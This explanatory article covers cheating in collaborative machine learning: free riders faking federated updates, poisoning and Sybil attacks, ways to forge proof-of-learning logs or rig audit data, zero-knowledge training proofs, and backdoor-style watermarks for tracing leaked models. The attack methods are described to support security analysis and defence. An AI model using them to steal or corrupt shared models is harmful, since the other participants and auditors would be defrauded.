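# Malicious participants in collaborative training: stealing results and distorting shared models

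## Training a model together and the ways to cheat

In collaborative training, several parties build one machine-learning model together, each contributing data, computing power or hardware that the others do not control. In federated learning, the best-known form, the data stay with their owners, who share only changes to the model. Parties can also train under encryption, inside protected hardware, or in open runs over the internet. In every form, participants need some access to the model or the training process to contribute. Dishonest participants can use that access to steal the result, by taking the model or a reward without earning it or by keeping the output from everyone else. They can also distort the model so that it works badly or serves their own ends.

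Parties usually train a model together because they would benefit from combining their data but cannot share it. For example, ten hospitals may together see enough cases of a disease to train a reliable model when one alone does not, but patient confidentiality keeps them from pooling their records. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) names confidentiality and legal constraints as the common obstacles, and also describes a single company that cannot bring its data from several regions into one place. The uses it lists include risk prediction for reinsurers, drug discovery and the mining of health records. The partners can also hold different kinds of records. A bank and a retailer in the same city may know different things about many of the same customers, and a joint model can use both sets of data.

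### One round of federated learning

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced the term federated learning for training on phones, which hold messages and photographs that make good training data and are also private. Their method runs in rounds. A central server, the coordinator, picks some or all of the participants (clients, in the vocabulary of this setting) and sends them the current weights of the model, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Each client then trains on its own data. It splits its examples into small batches and, for each batch $b$, moves the weights a short step in the direction that reduces the model's error:

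$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla \ell(w; b)$$

Here $\ell$ is the error and $\eta$, the learning rate, sets the length of the step. After one or more passes over its data the client sends back its new weights, and the coordinator forms the weighted average

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^{k}$$

where $w_{t+1}^{k}$ are the weights that client $k$ returned, $n_k$ is the number of training examples it holds, and $n$ is the total over all $K$ clients. Because the fractions $n_k/n$ add up to one, the coordinator gets the same answer if each client sends only its update, the difference $\Delta_k = w_{t+1}^{k} - w_t$ between its new weights and the ones it received:

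$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\, \Delta_k$$

The new weights go out and the next round begins.

Whether averaging separately trained networks works can depend on their starting weights. McMahan and colleagues averaged two small networks for recognising handwritten digits, each trained on its own 600 images. The average was a bad model when the two had started from different random weights, but when they had started from the same weights, it had a clearly lower error on the full training set than either network. Starting every round from the same weights therefore lets clients do a lot of training between exchanges. In the experiments, this cut the number of communication rounds by a factor of 10 to 100 compared with a method in which clients report after every step. Every client taking part in a round receives the whole current model as its starting point.

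A small example will serve for much of what follows. Ten hospitals with equally many examples train a model to read scans. Take one weight out of the millions in the model. In a certain round the hospitals compute these updates to it:

0.92, 0.94, 0.96, 0.98, 1.00, 1.00, 1.02, 1.04, 1.06, 1.08

Each hospital counts for one tenth, and the coordinator adds the average, 1.00, to the old value of the weight. All ten hospitals are honest, but their numbers differ because they treat different patients, so training on each set of records changes the weight by a slightly different amount.

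The coordinator sees the ten numbers but not the patient records behind them. If one hospital changed its number by $d$, the average would move by $d/10$, and the formula puts no limit on $d$. The coordinator also cannot count the records to check $n_k$, so unless somebody audits the hospitals, it has to trust each hospital's claim about how much weight it deserves.

### Encrypted training, sealed processors and open runs

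Secure multi-party computation (MPC) is a family of cryptographic protocols that let parties compute a joint result without showing each other their inputs. Many of these protocols use secret sharing, which splits a number into random-looking pieces. Suppose the first hospital writes its 0.92 as the whole number 92 and splits it among three servers, using remainders after division by 1009. It draws two random numbers, say 401 and 733, and chooses the third, 976, so that the sum of all three leaves the remainder 92. Any two of the pieces look random. If all ten hospitals do the same, each server can add up the ten pieces it holds, and the sum of the three servers' totals leaves the remainder 1000. Dividing by ten gives the average, 100, or 1.00 in the original units. No server has seen any hospital's number. Secure aggregation applies this kind of protection to federated learning, so that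 the coordinator learns the sum of the updates, 10.00 in the example, but no single update.

Adding shares takes little computation, but multiplying them generally requires the servers to exchange messages, and training a neural network takes a great many multiplications. Avent and colleagues note that cryptographers have known for decades how to compute any function securely, even among malicious parties, but that general-purpose protocols are often too slow for practical use. Researchers have therefore built special protocols for regression and neural networks, mostly for a few organisations or a small group of servers that do not conspire. Each participant holds its own data and a set of shares, and sees the finished weights only if the protocol reveals them to it. Cryptographers call a protocol secure if an attacker can do no more harm than it could if an imaginary trusted party collected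 everyone's inputs, did the calculation and handed back the outputs. Even that trusted party could be given false inputs, so MPC in itself protects the calculation but does not ensure that the inputs are true.

Instead of relying on the mathematics of MPC, the ten hospitals could use a trusted execution environment (TEE), a processor feature meant to keep a program and its data private and unaltered, even from the machine's administrator. They could agree on a training program, run it in a TEE on a rented server, and send it their records in encrypted form. Before sending anything, they would ask for an attestation, a signed statement from the TEE about which program it is running and in what state that program started. Avent and colleagues point out that an attestation identifies a program but does not show that the program protects the data. Somebody still has to demonstrate that, for instance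 by publishing the source code and a way to rebuild exactly the same program from it. Running time and patterns of memory access can also reveal information about the data unless the programmers take care to hide them. The party that hosts a TEE may see neither the data nor the weights, but it holds the physical machine and so could tamper with it.

In open training over the internet, volunteers or paid participants who do not know each other contribute processors, and the organisers divide the work among them. If the model fits on a single participant's machine, that participant can hold all the weights, as in federated learning. Otherwise, the organisers can split the model into blocks of layers, the successive stages an input passes through. Each participant then holds one block, receives intermediate values from the previous participant and passes its results to the next.

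Some schemes also have no coordinator. In the peer-to-peer designs that Avent and colleagues describe, each participant takes a training step and averages its weights with those of a few neighbours, and over many rounds the separate copies converge. Someone must still choose the model and its settings, and find the fault when training goes wrong. Avent and colleagues thought incentives for good behaviour might be harder to design without a trusted server. One idea they mention is a cryptocurrency deposit that a participant loses if it drops out.

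### Semi-honest, covert and malicious participants

A claim that a system is secure means little without an assumption about how far a dishonest participant will go. A semi-honest participant, also called honest-but-curious, follows the protocol but tries to learn more than it should from what it sees. The hospital that sent 0.92 can do this with simple arithmetic. It knows the weight before and after the round, so it knows that the average update was 1.00 and the total was 10.00. It subtracts its own update and finds that the other nine hospitals sent a total of 9.08, an average of about 1.009.

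A malicious participant may send anything and depart from the protocol in any way while pretending to be honest. In federated learning, it receives the same messages as a semi-honest participant but can also tamper with the training. Protection against malicious participants also works against weaker adversaries, but it tends to require more computation and communication.

*Security Against Covert Adversaries* (Aumann and Lindell, 2010) proposed a category between the two. A covert participant is willing to cheat only if it is unlikely to be caught. Aumann and Lindell argued that many businesses and political bodies behave this way because exposure would embarrass them. Their definition includes a deterrence factor, $\varepsilon$, between 0 and 1. If a participant tries a strategy that would succeed in cheating with probability $p$, the honest parties must detect it with probability at least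 $\varepsilon p$. A participant can still cheat successfully under this definition, but it risks being caught.

Their two-party protocol shows where such a number can come from. One party prepares several encrypted copies of the calculation, and the other opens all but one to check them. With three copies, a cheat who has falsified one escapes only if that copy stays closed, so the check catches it two times out of three. A second factor, which depends on how the parties feed in their inputs, lowers the overall chance of catching a cheat. With $\ell$ copies and $m$ random pieces for each bit of input, that chance is $\varepsilon = (1 - 1/\ell)(1 - 2^{1-m})$, which gives 1/2 for three copies and three pieces, and about 9/10 for ten of each.

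Whether a detection probability of $\varepsilon = 1/2$ deters cheating depends on the stakes. Suppose a hospital gains $G$ if it cheats successfully and loses $L$ in reputation or penalties if it is caught. In the strictest of Aumann and Lindell's three versions of the definition, a hospital that is caught learns nothing, so cheating is worthwhile on average only if $(1-\varepsilon)G > \varepsilon L$. To deter it, the loss must be at least as large as the gain at $\varepsilon = 1/2$, but only one ninth of the gain at $\varepsilon = 9/10$. In a weaker version, the hospital keeps what it learned even if it is caught, so cheating is worthwhile whenever $G > \varepsilon L$, and at $\varepsilon = 1/2$ the loss must be at least twice the gain to deter it. These thresholds assume that getting caught does real harm to the cheater, which is likely for a hospital with contracts and a public name but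 may not be true of a stranger on the internet who can return under a new name.

The coordinator can be dishonest too, and several of the protections participants want against one another depend on it doing its job. *Setup Once, Secure Always* (2025) presents a secure aggregation protocol that accounts for a coordinator sending different model weights to different clients and inferring things about their data from how their updates differ. *Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (2026), a survey that has not been peer reviewed, adds that a compromised coordinator can change how much each client's update counts or work with clients to plant hidden behaviour in the model.

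### What an insider knows

An outsider usually meets a model after its release and can only send it inputs and see its answers, which security researchers call black-box access. An insider in federated learning has white-box access: it knows the architecture and can read the weights, because the coordinator sends them to it. If the coordinator picks an insider only occasionally, the insider's copy goes out of date between rounds, which Avent and colleagues call stale white-box access. Insiders can steal a model more easily because they already have its weights. An outsider can in many cases reconstruct the weights from the model's answers, but this takes effort.

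Participants can also distort a shared model more easily than outsiders can. Someone who slips false records into an ordinary training set generally has to do so before training begins, without being able to adjust them later. A client in federated learning can skip the prescribed training and send whatever update would have the effect it wants. If it takes part again, it can check the new weights to see how its last update affected them, then adjust the next one.

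The insider may also know the defence. Suppose the hospitals' coordinator throws out any update that lies far from the rest. A dishonest hospital that knows this rule, and roughly knows that honest numbers fall between 0.92 and 1.08, can keep its false number inside that range and repeat it every round. Avent and colleagues warn that false updates with the size and spread of honest ones are hard to detect. Natural differences among the participants' data make detection harder still. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning*, a survey of more than 200 papers by Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues (2025), reports that such differences make poisoning attacks, in which a participant corrupts what the model learns, more dangerous. It also reports that they weaken robust aggregation, which combines updates in ways that limit the influence of a minority of false ones.

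According to *Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning*, white-box attackers have the most influence but are easier to find afterwards through logs and traces in their updates. That may be true of an attacker who goes for the largest possible effect, but it is less convincing for one who knows what the logs record and shapes each update to avoid detection. Tests of a defence should therefore assume that the attacker knows the defence's rule. Avent and colleagues also argue for starting from the strongest case, because a defence that really worked against an insider who writes its own updates would also work against outsiders and against participants who only falsify their data.

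### Ten hospitals or ten million phones

Federations come in two very different sizes. In an institutional (cross-silo) federation, the participants are organisations, usually fewer than a hundred (Huang, Huang and Liu, 2022, *Cross-Silo Federated Learning*). They are identifiable, keep their records from round to round and mostly take part in every round. In a device (cross-device) federation, the participants are phones or other small machines. Avent and colleagues give typical figures of a million to ten billion devices, with 50 to 5,000 chosen for each round and 500 to 10,000 rounds over one to ten days. At least 5 per cent of the chosen devices drop out of a round, and the coordinator keeps no identifiers that would let it recognise a returning device.

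A single cheat has far more power in the first setting, where one hospital out of ten supplies a tenth of every average. One phone among 1,000 in a round supplies only a thousandth, and it will probably never be picked at all. Over 1,000 rounds with a population of ten million, the coordinator picks a given phone 0.1 times on average. An attacker would need about a million of those phones to supply a tenth of every round. However, hospitals can sign contracts, audit each other and expel a member, and the threat of detection has some power to deter a covert participant. Defences that rely on records of past misbehaviour don't work among phones, because those records can't be linked to particular phones.

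Participants can increase their influence by colluding, either coordinating their attacks or pooling what they know. In the example, nine hospitals that shared their numbers with each other could subtract them from 10.00 and get the tenth hospital's update exactly, even under secure aggregation. Participants can collude within the same round, or those from an earlier round can pass on what they learned to later ones. Many MPC protocols are secure only while a certain fraction of the parties remains honest, so a large enough group of colluders can break a guarantee that holds against each member alone.

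A single party can produce the same effect without partners by posing as many participants, known as Sybil identities. An attacker who enrolled ten invented hospitals beside ten real ones would control half of the average if all had equal weight. A coordinator can also surround one real client with fake ones whose updates it knows, then recover the real update from the sum. Douceur argued in *The Sybil Attack* that without a central authority to certify identities, such attacks are always possible except under unrealistic assumptions about how equal the participants' resources are and how well they coordinate. An institutional federation can check who its members are, which stops invented hospitals but not collusion among real ones. The problem is harder for open training, because much of its appeal is that it admits participants without such checks.

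How a participant can cheat depends on what the training arrangement gives it access to. The table gives one example of theft and one of distortion for each arrangement.

| Arrangement | Stealing the result | Distorting the model |
|---|---|---|
| Federated learning | A hospital sends made-up updates, does no training, and keeps the model it receives each round. | A hospital sends crafted updates so that the model misreads one kind of scan. |
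| Secure multi-party computation | A party collects the others' shares of the final result, reconstructs it, and withholds its own share from them. | A party enters false records, and the protocol computes on them correctly. |
| Trusted execution environment | The owner of the machine attacks the hardware to read the weights inside it. | The owner of the machine interferes with the hardware so that the approved program computes something else. |
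| Open training over the internet | Participants who each hold a block of layers pool their blocks and assemble the whole model. | A participant passes altered intermediate values to the holder of the next block. |

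## Free riders, and proofs that the training was done

In federated learning, a free rider keeps the model it receives each round and returns an update that only looks like the result of training. Lin, Du and Liu (2019) first described such attacks in *Free-riders in Federated Learning*. They wrote that a client may free ride because it has no data that it can or will use, or because it wants to save computing time. Nakamura (2026), in *Dynamic Free-Rider Detection in Cross-Silo Federated Learning via Simulated Attack Patterns*, adds that the members of an institutional federation can be business rivals, and that their contracts provide no technical check that anyone did the agreed training.

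### Faking an update

The simplest free rider returns the model unchanged, so its update is zero for every weight. The coordinator can detect this by subtracting the model it sent from the one it got back. Lin and colleagues therefore considered a free rider that fills its update with random numbers between $-R$ and $R$, choosing $R$ from experience so that the numbers are about as large as those in other clients' updates.

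Resending old progress is more convincing. In the example round, the ten hospitals raised one weight by 1.00 on average. A hospital that kept the models from before and after that round can subtract one from the other and send 1.00 as its own update in the next round. This fake is the average of everyone's real work. It also resembles what the honest clients are about to send, since a model changes little from one round to the next after the first few. Two free riders who did this would send identical updates, which would expose them, so a more careful one adds random noise. The noise also lets the fake match the spread of values in a real update.

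Averaging can still give free riders a good model. Fraboni, Vidal and Lorenzi (2021), in *Free-rider Attacks on Model Aggregation in Federated Learning*, analysed clients that return the model unchanged, or unchanged apart from random noise. They proved that the average still converges in expectation to the model that the honest clients would have trained by themselves. Once the honest clients' updates cancel out, an extra zero doesn't move the average. Before that point, the zeros only slow it down. Suppose that each round of honest training shrinks a weight's distance from its final value to a fraction $h$ of what it was. If free riders supply a share $q$ of the average and send zeros, each round instead shrinks the distance to the fraction

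$$q + (1-q)h$$

With $h = 1/2$ and no free riders, the distance falls to 1 per cent of its original size in about 7 rounds. It takes 8 rounds if free riders make up a tenth of the average, 16 if half, and 90 if nine tenths.

The theorem requires that at least one client be honest and that the honest federation itself converge on average. The proof also approximates each client's error near its minimum by a quadratic curve and treats the randomness of training as Gaussian noise. The theorem guarantees convergence only in expectation, so single runs can scatter around the honest model, and the scatter grows with the share of the training examples that the free riders claim to hold. It vanishes only if the randomness of honest training and the free riders' added noise both fade to zero. The result doesn't cover free riders who resend differences.

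Fraboni and colleagues tested the theory with five honest clients on handwritten digits, small colour photographs and the text of Shakespeare's plays. The free riders, who had no data, made up about 15, 50 or 90 per cent of all clients. They used the change in the model during the first round to estimate how much noise to add. On the Shakespeare task, the final accuracy always stayed within the range seen in 30 runs with only honest clients. The error on the training data fell slightly more slowly with up to 50 per cent free riders, and with 90 per cent it did not reach its minimum in a reasonable number of rounds. Accuracy still held up because honest training reaches that level early and improves little afterwards. On a task that needed the full length of training, this many free riders would probably do more harm.

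### Telling a fake from unusual data

Many defences against harmful updates look for outliers, but a free rider can keep its update close to everyone else's. Lin and colleagues looked for subtler signs, mostly with one free rider among 100 clients training a small network on handwritten digits. They first tried an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses and reconstructs its input, and usually reconstructs unfamiliar inputs badly. But it reconstructed a free rider's update of very small random numbers better than any honest update, possibly because the numbers' narrow spread made them easy to memorise.

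A more elaborate detector, which also models how the compressed updates cluster, caught free riders that sent random numbers. Early in training, it missed those that sent back the difference between two shared models if the coordinator applied only about 30 per cent of each average update. That difference is then a scaled-down copy of a real update, so its values have a smaller standard deviation than those of an honest one. Lin and colleagues gave the detector this standard deviation as an extra input, and it then identified the lone free rider in all the variants they tried. When 20 of the 100 clients were free riders and each free rider added its own noise, no threshold separated them all from the honest clients. Detection became easier when clients joined only some of the rounds, because the two models that a free rider subtracted were then several rounds apart and their difference was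 conspicuously large. Secure aggregation would prevent this kind of detection because it hides the individual updates.

Honest clients can also look like free riders. A hospital with few records takes few training steps. If a large hospital's training moves the weights halfway to the best values for its own data in one round, the analysis by Fraboni and colleagues implies that a similar hospital with a tenth of the records moves them only $1 - 0.5^{0.1}$, or about 7 per cent, of the way. Its update is close to zero, which is what a lazy free rider sends. A children's hospital among nine hospitals for adults may pull the weights in a direction that no other hospital does, much as random numbers would. A coordinator that sets its threshold strictly enough to catch carefully faked updates may accuse both the small hospital and the children's hospital, although the shared model may lack the kind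 of records they hold.

Nakamura measured how much differences in clients' data matter when free riders train honestly at first and stop later. One existing detector, WEF-defense, requires each client to report how often each weight in a late layer moved more than average during training. It adds up the reports from all rounds, so early honesty can hide later cheating. Nakamura scored detectors by F1, which combines the share of accusations that are right with the share of free riders caught, and equals 1 for a perfect detector. In tests with photographs in 100 categories, 30 per cent of clients switched to resending old model differences after two honest rounds. WEF-defense scored 0.78 when clients held similar data but only 0.10 when they did not.

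Nakamura's own method relies on the coordinator having the same old models as the free riders. It calculates what report a resent difference would produce, looks for clients whose reports match, and judges each round separately. Its mean F1 was at least 0.90 in 39 of 40 main settings, which included a new attack that forges more realistic reports. In the tests, free riders made up less than half of the clients and all used the same kind of attack.

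### Rewards tied to contribution

A federation can also reward each client by its measured contribution, without deciding who is a free rider. In CFFL, one of the schemes that Nakamura reviews, the coordinator evaluates contributions on its own dataset and sends weaker models to clients that contribute less, so a free rider that scores badly gets less to steal. However, ten hospitals that cannot share their scans may not have a good common test set. A small honest hospital also receives a weaker model, although it may have joined because it could not train a good one alone.

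If a client's score rises with its number of training examples, the client can inflate the score by claiming more than it has. Nakamura gives all clients equal weight for this reason. An audit that counts records would catch a false total but not duplicated records. *Data-Free Contribution Estimation in Federated Learning using Gradient von Neumann Entropy* (2026) simulates a client that duplicates a very small set of records until it matches the average size, and notes that no score based only on the amount of data could expose it. The paper's proposed method computes scores without a test set and flags outliers. With one free rider among five clients, the method detected the free rider less reliably early in training and sometimes flagged an honest client.

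If clients are scored by how closely their updates agree with the rest, a free rider can score well by resending the difference between successive global models, because that difference is an average of earlier updates. Nakamura cites findings that RFFL, a similarity-based scheme, fails against this attack. Lin and colleagues expected the attack to pass accuracy checks too, because after the first few rounds it does not noticeably worsen the model. If the score builds up over many rounds, a client can earn a good one early and then stop training.

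### Logs that a verifier can recompute

Instead of judging the finished update, the coordinator can ask a participant to show its work. Jia and colleagues proposed a way to do this in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021). The trainer keeps a log of the model's weights at successive points, the data it used between them, signatures of those data, and settings such as the learning rate. A verifier starts from one logged set of weights, repeats the training step and compares the result with the next entry. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) writes the test as

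$$d\big(\theta_{i+1},\, g(\theta_i, x_i)\big) \le \varepsilon$$

where $\theta_i$ are the logged weights, $x_i$ the data for the step, $g$ the training rule, $d$ a measure of distance and $\varepsilon$ a tolerance. The verifier needs some tolerance because different processors round numbers differently. Repeating every step would cost as much as the training did. According to Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025), in *Verde*, verifiers therefore repeat the segments in which the weights changed most, on the assumption that honest training mostly changes them a little.

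A free rider can exploit both the tolerance and the selection rule. Suppose a single weight starts at 0 and ends at 1.00 in the finished model, and the tolerance is 0.01. A free rider with a copy of the finished model can invent a log of 200 entries, each 0.005 above the last. If the free rider also claims a learning rate too low for any real step to move the weight by more than 0.005, the verifier's result will always be within 0.01 of the next entry, whatever data the log names. A trainer who knows that the verifier checks only the largest changes can do those steps honestly and invent the rest.

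*"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* presented attacks in August 2021, five months after the proposal, and *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* presented more in 2022. Arun and colleagues conclude that such logs lack rigorous security guarantees and may suit only low-value tasks.

### Random audits and deposits

The verifier can close the second loophole by choosing steps at random after the trainer has handed over a log that it can no longer change. Suppose that recomputing a fake step always exposes it. A participant fakes 10 per cent of the steps in a long run, and the verifier recomputes 20 random ones. Each draw misses the fakes with probability 0.9, so the audit catches the participant with probability

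$$1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 0.88$$

In a run of 10,000 steps, checking 20 steps requires only 0.2 per cent of the original computation. Smaller frauds are harder to catch. If the participant fakes 1 per cent of the steps, 20 checks have only an 18 per cent chance of catching it, and the verifier would need about 210 checks for an 88 per cent chance.

A deposit turns this probability into a deterrent. Let $C$ be the cost of doing all the training, $f$ the fraction of steps that the participant fakes, and $p = 1-(1-f)^k$ the chance that $k$ random checks expose it. Faking saves $fC$. If the participant loses a deposit $D$ when the audit catches it, but keeps the model, cheating loses money on average when

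$$pD > fC, \quad\text{or}\quad D > \frac{fC}{p}$$

If honest training costs \$10,000, faking a tenth of it saves \$1,000, and with 20 checks the deposit must exceed about \$1,140 to deter this. A participant that fakes everything saves \$10,000 and fails any check, so the deposit must exceed \$10,000 to deter it. A smaller fraud never requires a larger deposit, because $p$ is never less than $f$. If the coordinator also withholds a payment until the audit is over, the required deposit falls by that amount.

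This is the same condition as for a covert participant who keeps what it has learned, with the deposit replacing lost reputation. A deposit therefore also deters a stranger who can return under a new name. But the condition assumes that the cheat could have trained honestly and only wanted to save money. A participant without data would otherwise have to stay out, so cheating gains it the full value of the model, $V$, and deterring it takes a deposit above $V/p$. A model trained on scarce medical records may be worth far more than one hospital's computing time. Revoking access afterwards does not retrieve a copy, though a watermark might help to trace it.

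Honest participants also risk losing their deposits. If rounding differences make one honest step in a thousand fail, a verifier that checks 20 steps will wrongly accuse an honest participant about 2 per cent of the time. The verifier can widen the tolerance to avoid this, but forged steps will then pass more easily.

### Two workers and a referee

Refereed delegation doesn't need a tolerance. A client gives the same job to two or more workers and compares their answers. If the answers differ, a referee finds the first point where they disagree and recomputes only that. Canetti and colleagues developed the idea for ordinary programs, and Arun and colleagues, most of them at the company Gensyn, later adapted it to machine learning in a system called Verde.

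During training, each worker regularly saves the state of the model and computes a hash of it, a short fingerprint that changes if any number in the state changes. Suppose two workers disagree about a run of 8,000 steps and split it into 20 intervals. The referee compares their fingerprints to find the 400-step interval in which they first diverge. The workers rerun that interval with more frequent fingerprints, which narrows the dispute to 20 steps and then to one. They then compare fingerprints of every operation inside that step, such as a matrix multiplication. Once the referee finds an operation for which both workers report the same inputs but different outputs, it carries out that operation itself to see who was wrong. This takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

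With 20 intervals at each level, the workers repeat less than 6 per cent of the training to settle a dispute. This requires a few hundred gigabytes of storage for a language model with eight billion weights. Using 100 intervals cuts the repeated work to about 1 per cent but raises the storage to a few terabytes.

Refereed delegation works only if honest workers get the same result, down to the last bit. Ordinary hardware does not ensure this, because rounding makes the order of additions matter. On a machine that keeps two digits, 1.0 + 0.04 + 0.04 gives 1.0 if it adds from left to right, but 1.1 if it adds the two small numbers first. Arun and colleagues wrote a software library that makes all hardware use the same order. The library made training a one-billion-parameter language model about 60 per cent slower on one type of graphics processor. They put the method's total overhead, including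 the duplicated work, at less than a factor of ten.

If at least one worker is honest, the referee will accept that worker's answer. If all are dishonest, the referee accepts a wrong answer, and if they all give the same wrong answer, no dispute arises. A single party can arrange this by secretly running all the workers, so the guarantee depends on somebody keeping Sybil identities out. The workers and the referee also need access to the training data. This suits participants who sell computing power, but a hospital cannot give its records to another hospital just to have its work repeated.

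### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof could let that hospital show it did the training while keeping its records private. The hospital first publishes a commitment, a value that fixes its records and weights without revealing them. It then expresses the arithmetic of training as equations and produces a proof that the hidden numbers satisfy them. Anyone can check the proof, and making a false one is computationally infeasible. A coordinator could therefore verify that an update came from the prescribed training on the committed records.

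The obstacle is the amount of computation these proofs require. Arun and colleagues estimate that producing a proof takes at least 10,000 times as much work as the computation being proved. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that proving training is much harder than proving that a finished model gave a certain answer, because training runs for a long time, carries its state from step to step and often involves randomness. Garg and colleagues built the first practical system in 2023, for logistic regression, a simple model without hidden layers. A later system, Kaizen, proves steps of neural-network training. Another survey, *Zero-Knowledge Proof-based Verifiable Decentralized Machine Learning in Communication Network* (2023), explains that each of Kaizen's proofs covers both the current step and the validity of the previous proof, so the final proof does not grow with the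 length of the run.

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compiles figures on the resources that earlier systems need. Besides the two above, it lists ZKAudit, which combines a proof of training with later audits, and Confidential-DPproof, which also proves that the training followed a method meant to limit what a model reveals about any one record. The table adds the result from *zkDL* (2023), whose prover is written for graphics processors.

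| System | Model | Parameters | Time to produce the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues | Logistic regression | 1,000 | 10 minutes, after about an hour for the commitment |
| Confidential-DPproof | Logistic regression | 41,000 | 100 hours |
| ZKAudit | Image network | 3.5 million | 5.5 minutes per step |
| Kaizen | Image network | 10.1 million | 15 minutes per step |
| zkDL | Eight-layer network | 10 million | Under 1 second per step |

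These figures come from different networks and implementations, so they don't allow a direct speed comparison between Kaizen and zkDL. At Kaizen's rate, proving a run of 10,000 steps would take 102 days, and Kaizen's network has only about a hundredth as many parameters as a small language model.

Fine-tuning is easier to prove if the trainer freezes the original model and trains only small added matrices, a technique called LoRA. *VeriLoRA* (2025) claims the first zero-knowledge proof system for LoRA. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports 16.8 seconds per step for a small set of added matrices and 31.2 seconds for a set twice as large. At 16.8 seconds per step, 10,000 steps would take about 47 hours. Checking the final proof took less than 0.2 seconds on a laptop.

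For much larger models, Liang and colleagues report proof times of 41 to 59 seconds for language models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. But their proof covers a single evaluation of a finished model on 512 tokens, or pieces of text, and not the training that produced it. They also calculated these times by adding up separate measurements of the main operations on synthetic inputs. An auditor could use the method to check that a model performs as claimed, but not to catch a free rider, who could commit to a copy of the shared model and pass the same evaluation.

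### Correct training on dishonest data

A proof of correct computation does not show that the training data were genuine. A hospital could invent records, commit to them, train on them exactly as prescribed and produce a valid proof. Faking the data this way would save no computing time, so proofs do deter participants who only want to avoid the work. They don't stop a participant who lacks data from using invented records to get the model. Lin and colleagues expected a coordinator to catch such a client by testing its update on held-out data, but this again requires a good test set.

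*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, July 2026) shows that a valid proof about a model can still mislead an auditor. It examines systems in which a company proves to an auditor that a secret model is accurate, fair or privately trained. In many of these systems, the company can see the audit data before it commits to a model. It can then build a training set that teaches the model the right answers on the audit examples and different answers almost everywhere else. The training and the proof are both correct, but one such model scored over 99 per cent on the audit data and under 30 per cent on fresh data from the same source.

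The main experiments used decision trees, and preliminary results suggest that the attack also works on neural networks. Standard statistical tests did not reliably distinguish the forged training data from the audit data. Of the nine published systems that Luck and colleagues examined, three were vulnerable outright and three more would be if the audit used public data. They stress that the cryptography still holds but certifies less than an auditor needs.

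Their remedy is to have the company commit to its model before the auditor draws fresh examples. The company then proves how the model performs on them. Suppose the auditor wants an error rate of at most 5 per cent and accepts up to 7 per cent on 10,000 fresh examples. A model with a true error rate above 9 per cent then has less than a one in a thousand chance of passing. Liang and colleagues use the same order in their protocol.

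In Confidential-DPproof, the company proves something about its training and has to choose the training data itself, so fresh test data do not help. The company can weaken one person's privacy by entering copies of their record, and the proof will still certify the full protection. Luck and colleagues suggest that each person could sign their record with their own key, so the company could prove every record came from a different person. In a hospital federation, this would also expose duplicated records, and invented ones if somebody checked that the keys belonged to real patients. Luck and colleagues leave open how to do this efficiently and whether it would withstand more general forgeries.

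## Copying the shared model out of the group

Every participant in federated learning, whether an honest contributor or a free rider, receives a complete copy of the model in every round. The members may have agreed to keep the model inside the group, but nothing in the protocol stops a member such as a hospital from selling its copy, retraining it for another purpose or using it after leaving the group. A leak can cost the group money and also help attackers evade the model. *ZK-Trace* (Karim, Raichur and colleagues, 2026) studies stations that jointly train a detector of interference with satellite navigation. Anyone who obtained a leaked copy could use it to search for kinds of jamming that the detector misses.

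The group can try to trace a leaked copy to the member that leaked it, or arrange the training so that no member ever holds a complete copy.

### Watermarks for the group and for each member

A watermark is a pattern that a model's owner deliberately puts into the model and can detect later. Some watermarks are stored in the weights. To read one bit, a verifier multiplies a chosen set of weights by secret numbers, adds up the results and checks the sign of the total. If two weights are 0.4 and 0.3 and the secret numbers are 1 and −1, the total is 0.1, which is positive and so stands for a 1. During training, a small penalty pushes each total towards the right sign. The verifier needs the weights to read the watermark, and a thief who sells the model as an online service is unlikely to hand them over.

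Other watermarks change how the model responds to certain inputs, known as triggers. A model for reading chest scans could learn to answer "pneumonia" whenever it sees a handwritten 7. This is a backdoor planted by the owner, and anyone who can send a few pictures to a suspected copy can check for it.

If all ten hospitals receive copies with the same mark, the mark can prove that a stolen model came from their federation, but not which hospital leaked it. WAFFLE uses a shared mark of this kind, which the coordinator adds by retraining the shared model on one set of triggers. FedTracker adds a separate string of bits to the weights of each client's copy. In FedIPR, the clients insert the marks, each with its own secret matrix. *FedCIP* (2023) also has the clients insert the marks, which lets it trace leaks while the group uses secure aggregation.

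*Traceable Black-box Watermarks for Federated Learning* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compares these and other schemes with its own, TraMark, and *EmbTracker* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) does the same with its own, also called EmbTracker. The two teams disagree about whether FedIPR can identify a leaker, and only Zhao and colleagues say it can.

| Scheme | Who inserts the mark | What the verifier needs | Identifies the leaker? |
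|---|---|---|---|
| WAFFLE | Coordinator | The model's answers | No |
| FedIPR | Clients | Answers or weights | Disputed |
| FedTracker | Coordinator | Answers for the group's mark, weights for the client's | Yes |
| FedCIP | Clients | Weights | Yes |
| TraMark | Coordinator | Answers | Yes |
| EmbTracker | Coordinator | Answers | Yes |

Xu and colleagues object to having clients insert the marks, because a client that plans to leak the model can skip the step, weaken the mark or forge another. But a coordinator that inserts the marks may need information that secure aggregation would hide, such as the individual client updates that TraMark uses.

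### Removing a mark from one copy

Averaging the clients' weights after each round also blends their individual marks. TraMark avoids this by keeping 1 per cent of the weights out of the average. It trains normally for the first half of the rounds, then picks this 1 per cent from the weights closest to zero, which usually matter least to the model's accuracy. Each client's copy keeps its own values for these weights, and the coordinator trains them on that client's triggers. In the main tests, the triggers were 100 pictures of one handwritten digit, with a different digit for each of ten clients.

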